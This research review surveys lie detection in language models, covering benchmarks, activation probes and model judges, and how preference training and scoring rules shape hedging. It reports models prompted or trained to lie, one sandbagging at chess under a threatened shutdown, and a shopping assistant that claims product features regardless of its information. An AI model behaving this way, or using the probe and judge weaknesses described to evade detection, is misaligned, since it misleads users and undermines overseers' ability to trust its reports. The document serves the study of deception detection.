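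These labels can be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a model check the answer key for the harmful questions. It flagged about 30% of the questions as having a wrong listed answer, more than one right answer, or no right answer. In Harm-Pressure Choice, it disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the samples labeled as Llama's lies and 13% of those labeled honest. Some of the supposed lies may therefore be correct answers. The Knowledge Report dataset draws on the same questions and might have similar problems.

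### What a judge can see in a transcript

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model acting as a judge was the best detector on Liars' Bench overall but could not detect the lies in the Knowledge Report dataset.

Many other lies are easier to see in the transcript. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in 2026, quotes an example from Liars' Bench in which the model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, says that a deceptive answer will follow, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. A judge can hardly miss this, but EleutherAI objects that the full answer isn't meant to deceive anyone.

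"I do not know the answer" is a claim about the model's own knowledge, so a judge cannot check it against facts about the world. It is false only if the model knows the answer, and the transcript does not show whether it does.

### A strong cue that disappears

Al Zami and colleagues examined Llama's replies in the Knowledge Report dataset, where the simplest way to detect lies is to flag every reply that denies knowledge.

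| | Denies knowledge | Other reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 125 | 14 | 139 |
| Honest | 135 | 1,865 | 2,000 |
| Total | 260 | 1,879 | 2,139 |

For a detector that only answers yes or no,

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of lies flagged − share of honest answers flagged) ÷ 2.

Here the detector, which flags denials of knowledge, catches 89.9% of the lies and wrongly flags 6.75% of the honest answers, for an AUROC of 0.916. The AUROC is high even though 135 of the 260 denials are honest, because Llama admitted knowing the answer in most of its 2,000 honest replies. If it had denied knowledge in 1,000 of those replies instead of 135, the AUROC would be only 0.70 with the same lies. Of Mistral's 1,697 denials, 1,020 were honest.

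Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest answers. A count of hedges, pronouns or anything else in the reply gives all 190 replies the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The cue had separated denials from admissions of knowledge, but it could not identify which denials were false.

### Probes built from role-play

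A probe might still tell identical replies apart, because it reads the model's activations instead of its words. Al Zami and colleagues built three of their main probes from role-play, a method that doesn't need any examples labeled as lies. They had each model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower, then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a reply scores higher the further its activations lie towards the deceptive side.

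One probe used 15 roles from earlier research. Another used ten new roles, including four characters who deny knowledge they have, and a third used both sets. On all of Llama's replies in the Knowledge Report dataset, the probe with the new roles had an AUROC of 0.919 and the combined probe had 0.912, almost the same as flagging every denial. The probe with the new roles was detecting denials. At the benchmark's usual threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

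On the identical replies, the three probes scored between 0.712 and 0.721. The researchers also scored the replies along 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95% of those scores reached as high as 0.733, so the probes did not clearly beat random directions. Random directions can score this high because the false and honest denials follow different questions, and the activations during a reply probably still reflect the question. A probe's score should therefore be compared with those of the random directions, not only with the chance level of 0.5.

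The table gives the AUROC of each probe on replies with the same wording. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers built comparable sets themselves, but Gemma's replies share only their opening sentence.

| | Lies / honest | Earlier roles | New roles | Both sets | Known vs. unknowable | Random directions reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78 / 112 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
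| Mistral | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.647 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435 / 128 | 0.504 | 0.550 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 34 / 85 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

None of the role-play probes beat the random directions on Llama or Qwen. On Gemma, the combined probe only matched them. On Mistral, however, the probe with the earlier roles did clearly better than random directions, so role-play probes do not always depend on wording alone.

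### Known and unknowable questions

The "known vs. unknowable" column shows a probe that Al Zami and colleagues designed to ignore the wording. They used 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they inserted a denial of knowledge as the model's reply, using the same two sentences for both groups. The probe is the difference between the two groups' average activations during these denials. Because the replies were the same, the probe could not learn to recognize a denial.

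It separated lies from honest denials on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, though 34 lies are too few to be conclusive. One explanation for the successes is that a model's activations during a denial reflect whether the model knows the answer.

But the questions still differ, in both the test and the training examples. A classifier that read only the text could distinguish the known questions from the unknowable ones 95% of the time, so the probe may have learned something about their topic or form. The honest denials in the test were also about questions that do have answers, but the model didn't know them. An ordinary probe, trained on honest and deceptive instructions, scored 0.779 on Llama's identical replies, not significantly worse than 0.793.

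Results on the Gender Secret models were mixed too. These models' lies and honest answers are all denials, though not in identical words. The researchers rebuilt the probe inside each model. It scored 0.861 on Llama, where random directions reached 0.824, and 0.440 on Mistral, which is below chance.

A detector can also score most lies higher than most honest answers, yet miss many lies when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on all of Llama's Knowledge Report answers, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Al Zami and colleagues also tried thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None of the six detectors they compared this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

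### A judge that uses its own knowledge

EleutherAI found that judge models can sometimes tell lies from honest answers better than chance, even when the wording is identical. The group asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, then selected 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired all 120 with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," which is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the other 60. Three judges from different model families reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

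The judges seem to have estimated what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves. For one judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, whether it could answer the question itself predicted whether Gemma's reply was a lie with an AUROC of about 0.82, without using the reply. When questions Qwen could answer were compared only with each other, and likewise those it couldn't, its ability to detect lies was not distinguishable from chance. The judges also did no better than chance on denials that couldn't be checked against an outside fact, such as those about the model itself.

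The reply's wording still did not help, because all the useful information came from the question. EleutherAI had also chosen questions that Gemma always or never got right, which probably made it easier to guess whether Gemma knew the answer than for questions of medium difficulty.

In the competition, EleutherAI's best text-based detector took advantage of this. Its judge first answered the question itself, then rewrote the suspect reply as a list of factual claims, without hedges, emphasis or filler, and finally assessed whether the reply was honest. The detector averaged an AUROC of 0.926 on the two sets of lies used to rank teams during the competition. Adding information from the suspect model's internals raised this only to 0.945. The organizers' simpler judge scored about 0.96 on one set but only 0.53 to 0.61 on the other.

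EleutherAI noticed that models sometimes seemed to hedge, or take longer to set up an answer, before asserting something that contradicted what they knew. But the models could deny a true statement immediately. The group calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no counts.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, with three other detectors on lies told by more than 30 open models. For the prompted lies, they took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then had the model answer them again with instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying. The judge saw the transcript and any reasoning trace, but not those instructions.

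They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers recognized as honest. Random guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored at least 0.85 on all but one of the models that write a reasoning trace, but 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Gemma 3, which do not write one. The other detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on these four models.

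The judge scored 0.87 on Qwen3-8B, which ranks slightly below Llama in general capability, so low capability does not explain the judge's failures. More likely, the judge could recognize a false trivia answer but, without the trace, could not tell from the wording whether it was a lie or an honest mistake. The result might be less extreme with another threshold, since the researchers counted a lie as detected only if the judge's rating was at least 8 out of 10.

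For the trained lies, Cooney and colleagues used two versions of Qwen to make 13 models, each with a hidden behavior. Some were trained to believe that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers used translation and other indirect tasks to check that the belief affected more than these denials. When asked to translate a sentence into French, one such model reasoned that the user was a woman and chose the feminine form "allée". Among models trained to believe the user was a particular gender, the belief affected 60% of answers for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other.

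They also discarded transcripts of lies if the reasoning trace did not clearly show the model's belief. The table compares balanced accuracy on prompted and trained lies. The judge's scores on prompted lies are for the two versions of Qwen before training.

| | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, including reasoning trace | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
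| Probe applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge's 0.82 shows that it could find the belief in traces the researchers had already selected for containing it, but not that the final answers sounded dishonest. The probe trained on instructions ranked the trained lies better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.75, even though its threshold was badly placed.

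Training may not be the only reason for the decline. When the researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt, the probe trained on instructions and the unrelated-questions classifier already performed at about chance. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its weaker results on the trained models probably come from training.

A probe's success on prompted lies can also be misleading. If one prompt encourages lying and another encourages honesty, the probe may be detecting which prompt the model received rather than whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates this with inserted replies that stated no answer and so could not be lies. Probes could still distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues removed the difference between prompts by placing a model's true and false answers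 after the same role-play instruction. Many earlier probes then failed to separate the true answers from the false ones.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and fellows, tested detectors that read only text. Models lied in 12 settings, which included defending a client against true accusations and playing chess badly to avoid a threatened shutdown. The researchers labeled the answers by comparing them with what each model said under neutral conditions. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels, and about a quarter of them were changed.

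When asked to identify lies without special training, Gemma 3 27B had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the prompt. Training Gemma models on half of the lie types raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but the AUROC on the other half was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting without training.

The detectors did best on new lies that resembled familiar ones. A detector trained on false claims of inability in one task also flagged deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. A detector can therefore recognize a familiar kind of denial without learning anything that applies to lies in general.

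A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting. The judge in the UK study scored near chance on Llama, but it had different information. In three of the four prompt formats that Hopkins and colleagues tried, the judge could read the lying model's instructions, which sometimes contained the reason to lie. Cooney and colleagues had removed those instructions.

Probes also have trouble with lies unlike those they were trained on, and sometimes score them as more honest than truthful answers. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on other examples and tested it on Mistral's answers. Its AUROC was 0.84 on Convincing Game but 0.13 on the Knowledge Report dataset. They suggest the model represents a false denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to a direct fabrication.

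Wording could also explain much of the reversal. Liars' Bench's own probe scored 0.12 on Llama's Knowledge Report answers. A detector that rated denials as more honest than other replies would score 1 − 0.916, or 0.084. A probe could therefore score very low just by associating denials with honesty, even if the model's activations for lying were not reversed.

Goyal, Cen and Ho compared text and activations more directly in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), using the four models from Liars' Bench. They trained detectors on the reply text, then added word probabilities, and then added activations one layer at a time. The first layer of activations was crucial for detecting lies, while further layers added little. More layers did not always help detect kinds of lie missing from the training data.

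## Why human cues carry over to models only in part

Theories of human lying and doubt hold that something in the speaker, such as unease, mental effort or a faint memory, affects the wording. A cue based on one of these should carry over to language models only if something in a model affects its wording in a similar way. Even then, instructions or training could hide the effect.

### Unease and mental effort

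According to the distancing theory, liars avoid "I" because they are uneasy about their lies. The experiments on lying models did not measure anything like unease, so any counterpart in models is conjecture. A model might still use fewer first-person pronouns when it lies because it imitates human liars, but people do not do this consistently. A prompt can also determine whether a model uses "I". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, a study of readers' trust, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) told models to begin their explanations with "I am", so both right and wrong answers contained a first-person pronoun.

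Cognitive load theories assume that lying uses up people's limited attention. A typical language model does about the same amount of computation for each token whether the sentence is true or false, so lying doesn't obviously leave less for grammar and vocabulary. A false answer may still be harder for a model than its usual one in some other sense, and a reasoning model might then write a longer trace before a lie. Longer traces did accompany wrong answers to mathematics problems, but those models were struggling with hard problems, not lying.

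### Memory of an event

Reality Monitoring compares memories of real events with memories of imagined ones. A model describing a hotel stay has neither kind of memory. Its sensory details come from texts by people who stayed in hotels, so there is no clear reason why a false story would contain fewer of them.

The closest thing a model has to a strong or weak memory is probably how often a fact appeared in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

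error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ.

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers a question can have, which is 364 for a birthday. N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration and should be small in a model that has only learned to predict text. If the singleton rate is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model gets at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies before any further training, and it holds even if the training data contain no errors.

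The result is about how often a model is wrong, but it also suggests why the model's wording may not reveal its errors. Sentences about someone's birth follow a pattern that the model has seen many times, so it can learn where the date goes. The date itself follows no pattern. People tend to hesitate when their memory of a fact is weak, but a model can write a wrong date as fluently as a right one.

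### The feeling of knowing

The feeling of knowing has the clearest counterpart in models. Steyvers and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, models and neuroscientists judged pairs of research abstracts, and both were more often right when they were more confident. The study measured a model's confidence by how much more predictable one abstract was to the model than the other.

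A model can have such a signal without reporting it accurately. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* had people and chatbots rate their confidence in their own answers to trivia questions. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet were better than people at telling which of their answers were right, but still not very good. People's ratings were essentially random. Models did worse in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, where the correlation between reported confidence and accuracy was −0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.18 for ChatGPT-4. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but the reported p-values imply only about 100 questions, too few to rule out a weak link.

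### Hedges learned from human writers

There is good reason to expect hedges to carry over. People tend to hedge when they are unsure, so a model that learns to predict human text has to learn when hedges are likely. The model also has an internal signal of what it knows, so it could learn to hedge when that signal is weak. Some evidence fits this. Models' answers with hedges were less accurate than those with boosters, and hedges were more common in wrong reasoning traces than in right ones for the same question.

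However, the hedges in the training text express the writers' doubts. An obituary gives a date of birth without a hedge because the family knows it. Kalai and colleagues mention that a fact may appear only once, in an obituary, which makes it hard for a model to learn. So the model may have seen some of the facts it knows least well only in confident sentences. If it only imitated people, it would hedge where people usually do, such as in forecasts, and not where its own knowledge is poor. Later training could connect hedges to the internal signal, but it could also teach the model to hedge for other reasons.

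### Instructions

Steyvers and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to explain the same answer with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". These differences came from the prompts, so they were not evidence of the model's confidence. One prompt also affected the answer to a physics question. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen A, but when told to explain briefly why it was unsure, it ended with "The correct answer is [D]."

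Instructions can also make a model say "I don't know" far less often. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the 4,326 difficult questions of SimpleQA. Without further instructions, it declined to answer 63.2% of them. When told that only correct answers would earn credit and to guess if unsure, it declined 1.5%. The share of correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but the share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. An "I don't know" from this model therefore depends on its trade-off between giving a wrong answer and giving none, as well as on its knowledge.

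### What raters prefer

Developers use preference training to move a chatbot towards answers that people like. Since people can't rate every answer, developers often train a reward model to predict the ratings, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If raters dislike hedges, the chatbot will learn to avoid them even when it is unsure.

Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities. They varied the opening of the response, for example "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Reward models commonly convert two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

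chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If this formula applies here, an average plain statement would beat an average hedged one 99.7% of the time.

The human ratings show a much smaller difference. In four collections of rated texts used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain text to text with hedges or boosters.

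Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty. But if hedged texts are wrong more often, raters who care only about accuracy will also reject more of them. The reward model's scores are stronger evidence of a penalty for hedging itself, because the questions were all of the same simple kind.

The balance of hedges and boosters also differed between stages of training. The original GPT-3 and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than boosters, while a version with preference training used more boosters. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 differed from the untuned ones in the same way. Preference training may explain these differences, though the stages may also have differed in other ways.

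Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which they did not test. Once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The explanation would then sound assured regardless of how confident the model was in the answer.

### Indifference to truth

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether preference training weakens the link between what a model claims and what it believes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth in order to contradict it.

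Their Bullshit Index compares a model's claims with its beliefs:

index = 1 − |r|, with r = (m₁ − m₀) ÷ s × √(q(1 − q)).

A belief is the probability that the model assigns to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it. The average belief is m₁ for statements that the model claims are true and m₀ for those it claims are false. The spread of all beliefs is s, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

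Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that only the first and third are true, r falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. If it claims the opposite of each belief, the index is again 0.01 because its claims still depend on its beliefs, so the index measures indifference to those beliefs rather than lying.

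In the main experiment, a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8b advised customers who wanted a certain product feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unknown. The table shows what the assistant told customers before and after preference training for user satisfaction.

| Assistant's information | Claims feature, before | Claims feature, after | Says unknown, before | Says unknown, after |
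|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

After training, the assistant usually claimed that the product had the feature, regardless of the information it had. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues found that the model's beliefs had changed much less than its claims, so the change in its claims was not simply due to confusion about the products.

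They also had OpenAI's o3-mini judge whether the responses contained four kinds of misleading language. Two concern wording. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement ("may help improve results in some cases"), and empty rhetoric is flowery language without substance. The other two are paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, and claims without evidence. The table shows how much more common each became after preference training, apparently in percentage points. BullshitEval is the researchers' own set of 2,400 scenarios with AI assistants.

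| | Shopping | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

These categories are hard to judge. Human raters barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although o3-mini matched the majority's view in 70% to 90% of cases. The researchers also trained small models specifically to satisfy users immediately, so the effects in the shopping results may be smaller when developers reward other qualities too.

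The rise in weasel words seems to contradict the finding by Zhou and colleagues that models with preference training favored boosters over hedges. Both findings may hold because raters dislike admissions of ignorance but don't mind vagueness that sounds positive. A customer is disappointed to hear "I don't know whether it works" but not "it may help in some cases." Both replies express uncertainty, but only the first makes clear what the assistant doesn't know.

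The same training weakened the link between weasel words and bad purchases. Before it, customers made worse purchases after responses with weasel words, with an estimated effect of −0.15 on the benefit they got from the purchase. Afterwards the estimate was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Customers therefore had some reason to treat vague language as a warning before the training, but not after it.

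Models also become vague on sensitive topics. GPT-4o-mini used weasel words in 91% of its responses to conspiracy theories presented in bad faith. On political opinions, the rate ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. A model can write "many experts say" about a conspiracy theory because the subject is contentious, even if it consistently rejects the theory when asked about it neutrally.

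### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also choose between models and training methods by their scores on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests lead models to guess. Of the ten influential tests they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. The others counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly. A right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. Guessing then earns p points on average, so it is better than admitting ignorance even if p is only 1%. If each error costs L points, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than 0 only when

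p > L ÷ (1 + L).

A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 3 points above 75%.

The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA without further instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher if each error loses a point, with −4.8 points per 100 questions compared with −56.2 for o4-mini.

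Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined to answer more often when the stated stakes were higher, but not often enough. With rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero and would have done better by answering nothing.

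The mathematics shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much those scores have influenced actual training. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on this test, so other considerations matter too. The argument also explains why models rarely say "I don't know" better than it explains why they rarely hedge, because a test that checks only the answer gives "probably 1931" the same mark as "1931".

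### How readers respond

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. The questions were multiple-choice for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and short-answer trivia for GPT-4o mini. Without seeing the model's internal confidence, participants estimated the chance that each answer was right.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' normal explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, each in a long version, a short version or a version without reasons. The table compares the ratings from the first experiment with only those from the second in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

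| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, normal wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

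With normal wording, readers usually overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matched wording improved both. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements of confidence without reasons.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on which questions were used. The researchers included many that the models were unsure about, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions, where the same level of trust would have been more justified.

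The estimated benefit of matched wording may also be somewhat too high, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the boundaries they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, still better than with normal wording. But matched wording did not help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could recognize that an answer was doubtful, but they rarely knew the right one.

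In a game by Zhou and colleagues, people decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answers about obscure capitals or look them up. They relied on plain answers and answers with boosters equally often, nearly 90% of the time, but on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. When hedged answers were always wrong and answers with boosters were always right, players learned to use these cues almost perfectly within about 20 rounds and made the correct decision 97% of the time over the whole game.

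Another group saw five wrong answers with boosters early in the game. Even after the markers became reliable, these players made the right decision only 86% of the time. Players who had seen five right answers with hedges recovered fully and reached 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that misplaced boosters do more lasting damage than misplaced hedges.

### Making hedges match confidence

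If readers can use reliable markers, developers could try to make models hedge in line with their internal confidence, most simply by prompting them to. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses prompts that encourage a model to reflect on its uncertainty, or that describe the model as having good insight into that uncertainty. Liu and Cohan found that this kind of prompt made the markers less distinct from each other.

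Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge instead. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions to estimate the model's internal confidence in each answer. They then added a hedge from a fixed table. For example, confidence above 0.55 and up to 0.70 became "likely", and anything above 0.90 became "certain". Finally, they trained the model on its own hedged answers.

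They measured success with a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |D − C|,

where D is how decisive a claim sounds and C is the model's internal confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. If D is 0.7 and C is 0.4, the score is 0.7. The researchers averaged the scores separately for each level of confidence and then across levels. By this measure, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets about 0.5.

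| OLMo 2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| After training | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Training the model to hedge helped much more than asking it to, which helped only a little. The training used only PopQA, but the improvement carried over to the other two sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. All three sets consist of short factual questions, so the results do not show whether the method works for long answers or advice. The new hedges may match the model's confidence, but they can be an odd way to offer a best guess. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us."

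Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) separated scoring confidence from putting it into words in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They first trained models to give each sentence a numerical confidence score that matches their internal confidence. Another model then rewrote the answer with hedges that fit the scores, the reader and the style.

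During training, the model also predicts what share of its confidence scores will be close to its internal confidence. The researchers compare this prediction with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If a model predicts 0.9 and the actual share is 0.5, Z is 0.84. When an answer's scores match the model's internal confidence better than average, the training multiplies the extra reward for this by 1 + Z, which is 1.84 here and would be 2 for a perfect prediction. This feedback reportedly improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. In tests on 10 tasks, the method preserved accuracy, and people preferred its hedges to those of the strongest competing method 96% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

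*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how confident its answers sound after it has written them. This method consistently did better than prompting, but the hedges it adds can only be as good as the confidence measure they are based on. The most reliable measure in the study requires several answers to the same question, which takes a lot of computation.

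### Markers as training targets

Training a model to produce a marker can make the marker more or less informative, depending on what the training rewards. If it rewards whatever raters like, a hedge may reflect their taste more than the model's confidence. Rewarding hedges that match the model's internal confidence can make them more informative, as it did for Eikema and colleagues. A hedge is then a report the model has learned to give rather than an unintended sign of doubt, so its reliability depends on whether the training still works on the question at hand.

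A model could also score well on faithfulness without becoming more useful. Its score improves if its hedges change to fit its answers, but also if its answers become more uniform to fit confident wording. Eikema and colleagues therefore checked that training hardly changed the range of answers, and Liu and colleagues added separate rewards for accuracy. Liu and colleagues also kept the hedges out of the reinforcement learning, partly because such training tends to make a model settle on a few phrases, and measures of faithfulness do not penalize repetition.

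The same problem can arise in reasoning traces. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes prompts that ask models to hedge uncertain steps and suggest wording such as "Actually, I should reconsider this." If a model then writes that sentence, it may be changing its mind or following the prompt.

These methods also don't address lies. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist says in all ten answers that the Moon landing was staged, Eikema and colleagues' procedure would label the claim "certain", even though the model would reject it outside the role.
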